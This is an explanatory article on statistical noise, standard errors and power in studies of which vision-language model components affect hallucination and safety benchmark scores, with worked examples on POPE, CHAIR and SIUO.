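# Benchmark noise, training-seed variance and statistical power in studies of which vision-language model components drive hallucination and safety scores

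## What does a component study of a vision-language model measure, and what makes its scores noisy?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. For example, a user can show it a photograph and ask what is on the table. Developers usually assemble such a model from existing parts, so researchers can replace one part, train the model again, and check whether it now invents fewer objects or gives fewer dangerous answers. This experiment, called a component study, measures the difference between scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule). But the scores would also differ somewhat if the researchers repeated the whole process without replacing any part.

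### The three components and their training

The vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each patch of the picture. The language backbone is a large language model, which on its own handles only text. It takes in text as a sequence of vectors for words or pieces of words and predicts what comes next. The projector converts the encoder's vectors into vectors the backbone can process alongside those for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with this design. Its encoder was CLIP ViT-L/14, trained to match images with captions, and its backbone was the chat model Vicuna. Its projector was a single matrix W, which converted the encoder's output Z into the backbone's visual input H = WZ. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix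 with a small two-layer network in the successor, LLaVA-1.5.

Training usually has two stages. In the first, the encoder and the backbone are frozen (their weights do not change) and only the projector learns. Training on captioned images (595,000 pairs for LLaVA, 558,000 for LLaVA-1.5) adjusts the projector's weights until the backbone can reproduce each caption from the projected image. In the second stage, the encoder stays frozen while the projector and the backbone learn together from instructions paired with model answers (158,000 for LLaVA, 665,000 for LLaVA-1.5). Developers often update only some of the backbone's weights in this stage, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). But the LLaVA-1.5 set-up remains a standard test bed, and *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) still uses its two datasets. One complete training run takes about 6 hours for the first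 stage and 20 for the second on eight A100 graphics processors, so it is tempting to train each version only once.

With this recipe, researchers cannot replace the encoder alone. The old projector does not fit the new encoder's vectors, so they must train a new one, and the backbone then adapts to that projector in the second stage. "The effect of the encoder" therefore means the effect on the finished model of choosing that encoder at the outset, with this data and this recipe.

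Training also introduces chance differences. A random seed (the number that starts the computer's random-number generator) fixes the projector's initial weights and the order of the examples. Even with the same seed, the processors may add numbers in a different order, causing tiny rounding differences that can grow over thousands of steps. *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (SR, 2025) repeats training five times with different seeds and five times with the same seed. Here, a training run means one complete training of one combination of components, and two runs of the same combination differ only in these chance effects.

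### How answers become a score

Hallucination here means object hallucination, in which the model mentions or affirms an object that is not in the image. Wrong colours, numbers and positions are hallucinations too, but the two tests below do not count them.

The usual yes/no test is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They took 500 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Three are about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear with objects in the picture (a keyboard where there is a laptop, for example).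 Each way of choosing gives its own set of 3,000 questions. A program scores each reply by looking for "yes" or "no". Accuracy is the share of correct replies. Li and colleagues prefer F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" replies that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes") as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model that replies "yes" to everything scores 50% on accuracy but 67% on F1. Word matching fails on a reply that contains neither word, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) adds an explicit request to answer yes or no.

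*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, which scores free descriptions instead. A program makes each word in the model's caption singular and uses a list of synonyms to map words to COCO's 80 object types, so that "player" becomes "person" and "hot dog" does not become "dog". An object counts as hallucinated if neither the object labels nor the human captions for that image contain it. CHAIR_i is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of objects mentioned, and CHAIR_s is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. Lower is better for both. If a caption mentions a woman, a cell phone and a bench, and the image has no bench, CHAIR_i is 0.33 and CHAIR_s is 1 for that caption. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) follows a common practice of using 500 random COCO images and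 captions of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because one false object is enough for a caption to count towards CHAIR_s, a backbone that writes longer captions has more chances to raise the score, regardless of the encoder's output.

A word list cannot determine whether advice is dangerous, so safety tests need a judge, either a person or another language model. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) contains 167 human-written pairs of image and question that are harmless apart but dangerous together, such as a view down from a rooftop and a request to encourage "exploring new worlds". The model under test gives three sampled answers to each pair. The judge receives the image, the question, a warning that explains the danger, a reference answer and the model's answer, and decides separately whether the answer is safe and whether it is useful. The safe rate is the share of all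 answers judged safe. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) also uses openly malicious requests and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model complies with. Nonsensical replies count as safe under that rule, so the paper also reports how often the model refuses. The attack success rate can mislead a component study, because a poor encoder that cannot make out the harmful phrase in the picture lowers the rate without making the model more careful. The judge in *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) uses finer categories, which separate specific warnings from vague ones and also mark excessive caution on harmless questions.

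### The factorial study

Developers often improve a model step by step. In their LLaVA-1.5 work, Liu and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter backbone while they introduced the new projector and then a higher-resolution encoder, and moved to a 13-billion-parameter backbone in the last step. This is a sensible way to build a good model, but it doesn't show whether the better encoder helps as much with the larger backbone, because no run in the sequence combined the old encoder with the larger backbone.

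A factorial study trains the missing combinations too. Each combination is a cell. Here is the smallest possible case, with invented accuracies in percent for two encoders and two backbones, the projector design staying the same:

| | Backbone X | Backbone Y |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 80 | 84 |
| Encoder B | 82 | 87 |

The main effect of a component is the difference in score between two choices of it, averaged over the choices of the other components. Encoder B beats encoder A by 82 − 80 = 2 points with backbone X and by 87 − 84 = 3 points with backbone Y, so the encoder's main effect is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 points. Backbone Y beats backbone X by 84 − 80 = 4 points with encoder A and by 87 − 82 = 5 points with encoder B, so the backbone's main effect is 4.5 points. The interaction is the difference between the encoder's two gains, 3 − 2 = 1 point, which means encoder B helps slightly more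 with backbone Y.

Suppose the run in the lower right cell had, by chance, scored 1 point lower, at 86. The encoder's main effect would then be (2 + 2)/2 = 2, the backbone's would be (4 + 4)/2 = 4, and the interaction would be 2 − 2 = 0. Each main effect would have fallen by half a point and the interaction by a whole point, although no component changed. If the upper left cell had lost the point instead, both main effects would have risen by half a point.

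Varying the projector as well increases the number of cells from four to eight, so each main effect is the average of four differences instead of two. Chance variation in any one cell then has less influence on the estimate, but the design requires four more training runs.

### A model of the score

For a single finished model, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger supply of possible questions. The score on question i is s_i = x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the average that the model would reach on that question over many answers, and ε_i is the luck of this one answer. A component study trains several models and may also rely on a judge, so it needs more terms. For one answer by one trained model to one item (a test question with its image):

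score = overall mean + component effects + training-run deviation + item difficulty + item-specific component effect + run-by-item deviation + answer sampling + judge error

- The overall mean is the average over all cells, runs and items, a fixed level that more data estimate better but do not shrink.
- The component effects are the main effects and interactions that the researchers are after, and more data do not shrink these either.
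- The training-run deviation is how much better or worse this run turned out, over the whole benchmark, than the average run of its cell, and only more runs average it out.
- Item difficulty is how much easier or harder than average an item is for every model; it shrinks with more items, and it cancels from a comparison in which all models answer the same items.
- The item-specific component effect is how much more or less a component choice matters on this item than on the average item (encoder B might help only with small objects), and more items shrink it while more runs do not.
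- The run-by-item deviation is what is peculiar to this run on this item, as when two runs of a cell have equal totals but fail on different questions, and it shrinks with more runs and with more items.
- Answer sampling is the gap between one answer's score and the model's average over many answers to the item, and more answers, items or runs all shrink it.
- Judge error is the gap between the label an answer received and the label it deserved, of which more answers, items or runs shrink the haphazard part but not a steady bias.

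The sum is an approximation. A yes/no item yields 0 or 1, so the terms for the model and the item can at best add up to the probability of a correct answer, and F1 and CHAIR_i are ratios, not averages over items. The sum still shows that one kind of data cannot replace another. Miller considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of the mean score over n questions, with K answers to each, is then (1/12 + 1/(6K))/n. A second answer per question removes a third of the variance, but even thousands of answers cannot remove more than two thirds, because the 1/12 comes from the choice of questions.

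Likewise, with one training run per cell, the training-run deviation cannot be separated from the component effect, even with ten thousand extra items. Researchers can train a cell several times and calculate the run-to-run SD (s), the standard deviation of the benchmark score across those runs on the same items. It includes the training-run deviation plus whatever run-by-item, answer and judge noise remains after averaging over items. A consistent judge bias is harder to detect because it may not appear in s at all. If the judge gives higher scores to long answers and backbone Y produces long answers, the bias is included in the backbone's main effect.

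Whether the item terms count as noise depends on the claim. A study can ignore the choice of questions if its claims are only about these 3,000 POPE questions, but not if it concludes that encoder B hallucinates less, because that conclusion also applies to pictures outside the benchmark.

### Standard error, power and the minimum detectable effect

The standard error (SE) of an estimate is its standard deviation over repetitions of the study. If one trained model answers 80% of 400 independent yes/no items correctly, the usual formula gives an SE of √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. This SE includes variation from drawing new items and answers, but not from training the model again. A claim about an encoder, rather than one set of trained weights, needs an SE that includes both.

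Suppose the encoder's main effect of 2.5 points in the invented table has an SE of 1 point, with all sources of noise included. The significance level is the probability of declaring an effect when there is none. At the usual two-sided level of 5%, researchers declare an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 SEs from zero in either direction, so 2.5 points is significant. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size. If encoder B really is 2.5 points better, estimates from repeated studies would scatter around 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. About 71% of them would exceed 1.96, so each study would have about 71% power and a 29% chance of missing the effect.

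The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that a study detects with a chosen power, by convention 80%. It equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 SEs (80% of a normal distribution falls below 0.84 standard deviations above its mean), or 2.8 points here. That is slightly larger than the effect this study reported, so the study had less than 80% power to detect an effect of that size. Each cell's error has twice as much weight in the interaction as in a main effect. If the errors in the four cells are independent and equal in size, the interaction has an SE of 2 points and an MDE of 5.6 points, but its estimate is only 1 point. A non-significant interaction in such a study is therefore little evidence that the encoder and the backbone act independently.

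## How much does a score depend on which questions the benchmark contains?

The SE of 1 point in the invented example was an assumption. For a real benchmark, researchers can calculate the part of the SE that comes from the choice of questions from just the finished models' item-by-item scores. For a single model, this part is roughly two thirds of a point on a POPE set. On a test with fewer than a hundred items, it can exceed 5 points, which is larger than the effect that many component changes could plausibly have.

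### The standard error of one score

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a randomly drawn item correctly. A correct answer scores 1, which is 1 − p above the mean, and a wrong answer scores 0, which is p below it. The variance of one score is the average squared distance from the mean:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent scores add up, so the total over n items has variance np(1 − p). The mean is this total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Therefore

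SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 86% on 3,000 items has a standard error (SE) of √(0.86 × 0.14/3,000) = 0.0063, or 0.63 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 84.8% to 87.2%. An accuracy of 50% on 96 items has an SE of 5.1 points and a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. To halve the SE, a study needs four times as many items.

The formula requires item scores of 0 or 1. If a judge awards partial marks, the SE is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. Miller points out that the technical report on the Llama 3 models used p(1 − p) for fractional scores too, which tends to make the SE too large.

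n should be the number of items a study actually scored, which varies between papers even on the same benchmark. Studies usually score CHAIR on 500 photographs, but Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, used 4,946. They also ran HallusionBench, a test with misleading and altered figures, and grouped its 1,129 questions into 447 paired items. The table applies the formula to these cases and to the 167 pairs of *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (SIUO). The scores are typical of 7-billion-parameter open models, except the 50% for SIUO, which is the worst case.

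| Test | Items | Scoring | Score | SE in points, if items are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, one set | 3,000 questions | Yes/no word matching | 86% | 0.63 |
| POPE, three sets pooled | 9,000 questions | Yes/no word matching | 86% | 0.37 |
| HallusionBench | 1,129 questions | Yes/no word matching | 64% | 1.4 |
| CHAIR_s, usual sample | 500 captions | Word list | 53% | 2.2 |
| CHAIR_s, large sample | 4,946 captions | Word list | 53% | 0.71 |
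| SIUO | 167 pairs | Judge | 50% | 3.9 |

If a model always got the questions within a HallusionBench pair either all right or all wrong, the effective sample size would be 447 and the standard error would be 2.3 points instead of 1.4.

For other tests, the number of scored items gives the SE directly. This applies to the hallucination benchmarks AMBER and MMHal-Bench and to the safety benchmarks MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and VLGuard, wherever a study reports a simple pass rate:

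| Items scored | SE at 50% | SE at 86% | SE at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

### Two models on the same questions

Component studies compare models, so the relevant standard error (SE) is that of the difference between two models' scores. If two models with 86% accuracy each answered their own 3,000 items, the variances of their scores would add, and the difference would have an SE of √(0.63² + 0.63²) = 0.90 points. Usually both models answer the same items, so item difficulty cancels out of the difference.

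A paired comparison uses this. For each item, researchers subtract model A's score from model B's. The result is +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 if the models agree. If the models disagree on a share q of the items and their accuracies differ by δ, the variance of these item differences is q − δ², so

SE of the difference = √((q − δ²)/n)

If two equally accurate models disagree on 8% of 3,000 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.08/3,000), or 0.52 points. If the models were tested on different items, each would need about 9,000 to reach the same precision. Miller writes this standard error as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r), where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. In this example, r is 0.67.

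Suppose only B is right on 135 items and only A is right on 105. B leads by 30 items, or 1 point. This lead is 1.94 standard errors in the paired comparison, just short of significance at the 5% level, but only 1.1 standard errors in the unpaired one.

The benefit of pairing depends on how often the two models disagree, which varies between pairs of models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) lists measured disagreement rates for text models on eleven families of benchmarks, but for any other benchmark it tells users to measure the rate on their own two models first. Two vision-language models with different encoders may well disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy. At 15% disagreement, the SE would be 0.71 points. At 24%, the rate for two models that each score 86% and make unrelated errors, pairing would not reduce the SE.

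The method extends to a factorial study. With encoders A and B and backbones X and Y, each item i has its own estimate of the encoder's main effect:

d_i = ½[(s_BX,i − s_AX,i) + (s_BY,i − s_AY,i)]

The standard deviation of d_i across items, divided by √n, is the SE of the main effect due to variation in items and answers. For the interaction, researchers subtract the first bracket from the second, omit the ½, and calculate the SE in the same way.

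### Several questions about one photograph

So far we have treated the items as independent, but a POPE set asks six questions about each of its 500 photographs. If a photograph is dark or crowded, all six questions may be harder than average, so six answers about it carry less information than answers about six different photographs. Statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster.

Miller corrects the SE with a sum over pairs of questions in the same cluster:

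SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_i,c − s̄)(s_j,c − s̄))

Here s_i,c is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall mean. The product is positive when the scores on two questions about the same photograph are both above or both below the mean. If the scores within each photograph are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the SE for POPE stays at 0.63 points. If all six scores always agree, the SE rises to 1.55 points, the same as for 500 independent items. Between these extremes, with m questions per cluster and a correlation ρ between their scores, clustering multiplies the SE by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

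Miller measured this ratio for Anthropic's language models on three text benchmarks. The clustered SE was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP (9,622 questions about 588 passages), 1.88 times on MGSM (250 maths problems in ten languages) and 1.10 times on RACE-H (3,498 questions about 1,045 passages). By the formula above, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.54, 0.28 and 0.09. Correlations in that range would put the SE for a POPE set between about 0.8 and 1.2 points.

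POPE may behave differently from a reading test, however. Half of the questions about each photograph concern objects that are present. If something in a photograph inclines the model to say yes, the model will tend to get these questions right and the ones about absent objects wrong. The resulting negative products lower the SE and could bring it below 0.63. Checking this requires item-level scores, so a study should use them to calculate the clustered SE and report the number of photographs next to the number of questions.

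Researchers compute the clustered SE of a difference from the paired item differences d. They subtract the mean difference from each d, add up the results within each photograph, and square each of the 500 sums. They then add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. A correlation of 0.1 between the differences within a photograph would raise the SE in the paired example from 0.52 points to 0.63.

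Clustering also means that adding new groups of related questions lowers the SE more than adding the same number of questions to existing groups. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) examines a text benchmark with 100 templates for maths problems, each filled in 20 times with different details. A model's accuracy in one language has an SE of 2.29 points, and halving it would take about 400 templates. Going from 10 versions per template to 20 reduces the SE by only 3%, and unlimited versions would reduce it by at most another 3.4%. In POPE, photographs correspond to templates. If ρ were 0.2, the SE would be 0.90 points. Doubling the questions per photograph from six to twelve would lower it to 0.80, whereas doubling the photographs to 1,000 would lower it to 0.63.

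*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalluScope, a benchmark that spreads its questions more widely. Each of its two subsets has 3,000 photographs with four questions each: one about a present object, one about a random absent object, one about a plausible absent object, and one that wrongly assumes the plausible object is there. HalluScope scores each type separately, so each score uses one question per photograph and its SE needs no correction for shared photographs. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly denied 86.8% of the plausible absent objects in the first subset, with an SE of 0.62 points.

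Pooling the three POPE sets gives less precision than 9,000 different questions would. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same recall for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 78.69%, on all three sets, which differ in how absent objects are chosen. Recall depends only on the questions about present objects, so the sets apparently repeat those questions. If so, the 9,000 questions include at most 6,000 different ones, and the SE of 0.37 in the table is too small.

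### CHAIR and other ratios

CHAIR_s is the share of captions with a hallucinated object, so the formula for a proportion applies, with each caption as one item. The uncertainty in CHAIR_i is harder to estimate because both of its counts, hallucinated objects and objects mentioned, change with the photographs. Suppose one caption mentions two objects, one of them hallucinated, and another mentions eight, all present. CHAIR_i is 10%, although the average of the two captions' rates is 25%, because the longer caption counts four times as much. Researchers also can't treat the ten mentions as independent items, because mentions in one caption depend on the same photograph and on each other.

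The usual solution is the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new benchmark. From 500 photographs, a program draws 500 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It takes all the object counts from both models' captions for each drawn photograph, then recalculates CHAIR_i for each model and the difference between them. After a thousand or more repetitions, the standard deviation of the differences estimates the SE, and the middle 95% of them form an interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages but accepts it for more complicated estimators. CHAIR_i and the F1 score on POPE are both of this kind. For POPE, the program should draw whole photographs with all six questions, since drawing single questions would break up the clusters.

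Tiwari and colleagues used this paired bootstrap when they altered the attention weights of three already trained models to reduce hallucination. For Pixtral-12B on 4,946 photographs, they report a change of −0.83 points in CHAIR_i, with an interval from −1.26 to −0.33, and of −0.36 in CHAIR_s, with an interval from −0.85 to +0.17. The two labels appear to be swapped, because the paper gives the unaltered model a CHAIR_s of 34% and a CHAIR_i of 65%, and the share of captions with any false object is normally the higher of the two. With either labelling, the intervals imply SEs of about 0.25 points, compared with about 0.95 if the two versions had been tested on separate sets of photographs. Pairing reduces the error unusually well here because the altered model shares most of its weights with the original, and it will probably help less when comparing models with different encoders. The intervals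 are somewhat rough because they come from 200 resamples, so only about five results lie beyond each end.

Alvi and colleagues drew new test sets instead. They tested a way of steering LLaVA's internal states during generation on ten independently sampled panels. Each panel had 3,000 questions for each of POPE's ways of choosing absent objects, and the CHAIR panels had 500 photographs each. All methods answered the same panels, and F1 and CHAIR_i were calculated within each panel before averaging. This design makes the SE easy to obtain, even for a ratio with clustered questions: take the difference between two methods on each panel, and divide the standard deviation of the ten differences by √10. (If panels share photographs, the result will be somewhat too small.)

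But the paper reports only the means over ten panels. The new method has a CHAIR_s of 29.0%, against 30.5% for a simpler version that intervenes equally often. If the panels did not overlap, 5,000 captions per method would give this 1.5-point difference an unpaired SE of about 0.9 points. The paired SE could be much smaller, but the published means are not enough to calculate it, and Alvi and colleagues write that the stability of the margin "remains to be established". Every CHAIR_s value in their table is a multiple of 0.5, although a mean over 5,000 captions could be any multiple of 0.02. Either the table rounds the values or they come from fewer captions than the description suggests.

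### Small tests and scores near 0% or 100%

An interval of 1.96 SEs on either side of the score relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how accurate this interval is for small tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated 20,000 sets of results for each of four test sizes, from 3 to 100 items, with known true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often at smaller sizes.

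The normal interval fails most obviously when a model gets everything right. If all 96 answers on a safety test are safe, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that no further question could produce an unsafe answer. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample contains only safe answers. With 94 safe answers out of 96, the normal interval runs from 95.1% to 100.8%, even though a score can't exceed 100%.

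One replacement is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate p for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 SEs, where the SE uses that p instead of the observed score. Writing p̂ for the observed score and z for 1.96, the interval is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for 96 safe answers out of 96 is 96.2% to 100%. For 94 out of 96, it is 92.7% to 99.4%, which extends further below the score of 97.9% than above it.

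The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, which initially assumes that all true rates are equally likely. After S successes in n items, the true rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 96 out of 96, it runs from 96.3% to just under 100%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both replacements contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, even for small tests. The simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian interval because they drew true accuracies from the same uniform distribution it assumes. With other distributions, its coverage still generally did not fall below that of the normal interval.

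For F1, they extend the method to the counts of true and false positives and negatives. A program draws plausible values for the share of answers in each of these four categories and calculates F1 from each draw. Clustered questions need a more complex model, in which each cluster has its own accuracy. Of the methods they compared, only this one gave correct intervals for small clustered tests. Miller's clustered SE and the Wilson interval both gave intervals that were too narrow. This matters for safety tests such as SIUO, whose 501 answers come from only 167 pairs, with three answers per pair.

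Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no exact number of items above which the normal interval is safe. The interval is adequate for one POPE set with a score of 86%, provided the standard error accounts for clusters. But a 500-item safety test with ten equal categories has only 50 items in each, so a claim that an encoder helps in one category needs the small-sample methods even if the overall score does not.

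### Are the questions a sample?

In the paired example, B led A by 30 of 3,000 questions, and the difference fell just short of significance. Someone who cares only about these 3,000 questions could argue that the choice of questions is not a source of error, so there is nothing to test. If both models always choose their most probable next word, a rerun will produce the same answers and the same 30-question lead.

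Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two quantities behind this disagreement in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's overview, *New Report*, compares intervals for both, using language models' results on a text benchmark of science questions. The simple SE, the standard deviation divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, where only the variation between repeated answers to the same question counts. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

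There is a good argument for the fixed view, since nobody drew the questions at random. People wrote SIUO's pairs by hand, and POPE picks its adversarial objects by a rule. Miller describes the "super-population" he assumes as hypothetical and unseen, so it is hard to say which other questions the SE refers to. The fixed view is plainly right for some purposes, such as checking whether a published leaderboard score is reproducible.

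But a claim that an encoder reduces hallucination extends beyond the benchmark. If the encoder's lead depends on a few dozen of the 500 photographs, another equally suitable set might reverse it. The sampled-items SE is therefore appropriate for such claims, and NIST likewise considers generalized accuracy reasonable for them. This error is not zero when the items weren't sampled at random. The true uncertainty may even be larger than the formula gives, because a hand-picked set can also be unrepresentative in ways that can't be detected from its own scores.

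Analysts can get a smaller SE for generalized accuracy by making more assumptions. Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and assumes the difficulties follow a known type of distribution. In NIST's comparison, this method gave similar accuracies to the simple average, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on the assumption about difficulties, which analysts can at least partly check against the data.

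Resampled panels make the wider set of possible questions less hypothetical, because the photographs come from a definite collection, COCO. However, as Alvi and colleagues acknowledge, the scores are no longer directly comparable with published results on the official POPE questions. Researchers also can't learn from panels of everyday scenes how the encoder would do on medical scans or screenshots, however many panels they draw.

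## How much does one trained model's score change when the test is repeated or reworded?

The same trained model can score differently when it takes the same test twice. It usually draws each token of its answer at random from the probabilities it calculates, so it may get an item right in one test and wrong in the next. Rewording the question can also change its answers, often on many items at once. Averaging repeated answers reduces the effect of the random draws, but not of the wording.

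### Several answers to each item

If a single answer's score varies around the item average x_i with variance σ_i², and the model answers each of n items K times, the variance of its mean score is

(Var(x) + mean of σ_i² / K) / n

Var(x) is the variance from sampling items, and K does not affect it. The other term is the variance from sampling answers, and drawing ten answers per item reduces it to a tenth.

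For two models that answer the same items, Miller gives the minimum detectable effect (MDE) as

MDE = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n)

Here ω² is the variance across items of x_A − x_B, the difference between the two models' average scores on an item. Pairing makes ω² small if the same items are hard for both models. It does not reduce σ_A² or σ_B², because the two models' random draws are independent.

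Miller's example has 198 items, σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6 and ω² = 1/9. Increasing the number of answers per item, K, from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect (MDE) from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, so any further improvement requires more items. The value of 1/9 seems to be a slip, because Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' item averages, which gives ω² = 1/12. With that value the MDE falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so the conclusion hardly changes. For the 167 pairs of SIUO, ω² = 1/12 and the same σ_A² and σ_B² would give an MDE of 14.0 points with one answer per pair and 9.6 with the usual three.

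Researchers should average the K answers to each item, then calculate the SE from the item averages. If they treat 1,980 answers to 198 items as 1,980 independent items, the SE will be too small.

On a yes/no test like POPE, researchers can remove answer-sampling noise completely with less computation. If the model's reply starts with "yes" or "no", they can use the model's probability for the correct word as the item's score, which has the same effect as averaging unlimited answers. This doesn't work for captions or safety replies, which take many tokens.

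### Why not lower the temperature?

The temperature setting controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 1, the model samples tokens according to the probabilities it has calculated, and lower settings favour the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token. Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove answer-sampling noise.

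In the earlier case, where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance of one answer at temperature 1 is 1/12 between items plus 1/6 from answer sampling, or 1/4 in total. At temperature 0, the model gets an item right if its chance was above one half and wrong otherwise. This removes the answer-sampling variance but raises the variance between items to 1/4. The total for one answer is therefore unchanged, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

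Changing the temperature may also change the expected score. If the model's chances of answering each item correctly range evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0, because three quarters of the items have a chance above one half. This can reverse a comparison. For example, suppose encoder A gives the model a 60% chance on every item, while encoder B makes it certain to be right on 80% of items and certain to be wrong on the rest. Encoder B leads by 80% to 60% at temperature 1, but encoder A leads by 100% to 80% at temperature 0.

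Miller makes an exception for studies of the model at the lower temperature. A component study falls under this exception if its claim is about models that users will run with greedy decoding. Such a study gains almost nothing from repeated answers and should test more items instead.

### Which source of noise is larger?

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures how much of the variance in score differences between language models comes from sampling items and how much comes from sampling answers. It compares every pair of models on each of several text benchmarks, including tests of coding and mathematics, for more than 100,000 pairs in total. Separating the two sources of variance requires several answers per item, and on the maths benchmark MATH500 each model gave about 1,000 answers per item.

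At temperatures from 0.7 to 1, answer-sampling noise was usually larger than item-sampling noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the item-sampling SE was typically less than half the answer-sampling SE. Wang's explanation is that language models are trained on similar data with similar methods, so the same questions are hard for models of similar ability. Most of the effect of item difficulty then cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's, while the noise from their randomly sampled answers adds up.

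The total noise was also easy to predict. With one answer per item, the variance of the difference between two similar models was usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's item scores, so the SE of the difference is about the same as the SE of a single score. For two models with 86% accuracy on a POPE set, this rule would give an SE of 0.63 points, which corresponds to the two models disagreeing on 12% of the questions.

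Wang shows the practical consequences for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | SE of the difference, in points | Smallest significant difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column shows the smallest observed difference that is significant at the 5% level. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is larger, at about 11 points for the paired comparison with one answer and 3 to 6 points with averaging. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the balance may differ for hallucination and safety scores.

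Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026), in *VANTAGE-Bench*, came to the opposite conclusion for vision-language models. Their benchmark covers eight tasks, mostly on footage from fixed cameras in places such as warehouses and highways. They used greedy decoding and ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times with different seeds on five of the tasks. The table sets the standard deviation (SD) over the three runs beside the item-sampling SE, calculated here from their bootstrap intervals:

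| Task | Items | SD over three runs, in points | Item-sampling SE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event verification | 163 | 0.31 | 3.9 |
| Video question answering | 1,195 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| Spatial pointing | 1,005 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Dense video captioning | 104 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Object tracking | 200 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

Bhat and colleagues call item sampling the dominant source of uncertainty. Greedy decoding does not use the seed, so the small remaining variation probably comes from rounding differences in the processors. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the SD. If the scores are normally distributed, an SD of 0.42 from three runs is compatible with a true SD from 0.2 to 2.6 points, although five small values in a row make a large true SD unlikely.

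Item-level scores would give a better estimate. Wang recommends calculating the variance of the answers to each item, averaging across items and dividing by the number of items. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, this estimate had a variance about 500 times smaller than one based on the five total scores. The method requires the random draws to be independent across items, so it does not work for retraining, which can change many answers together.

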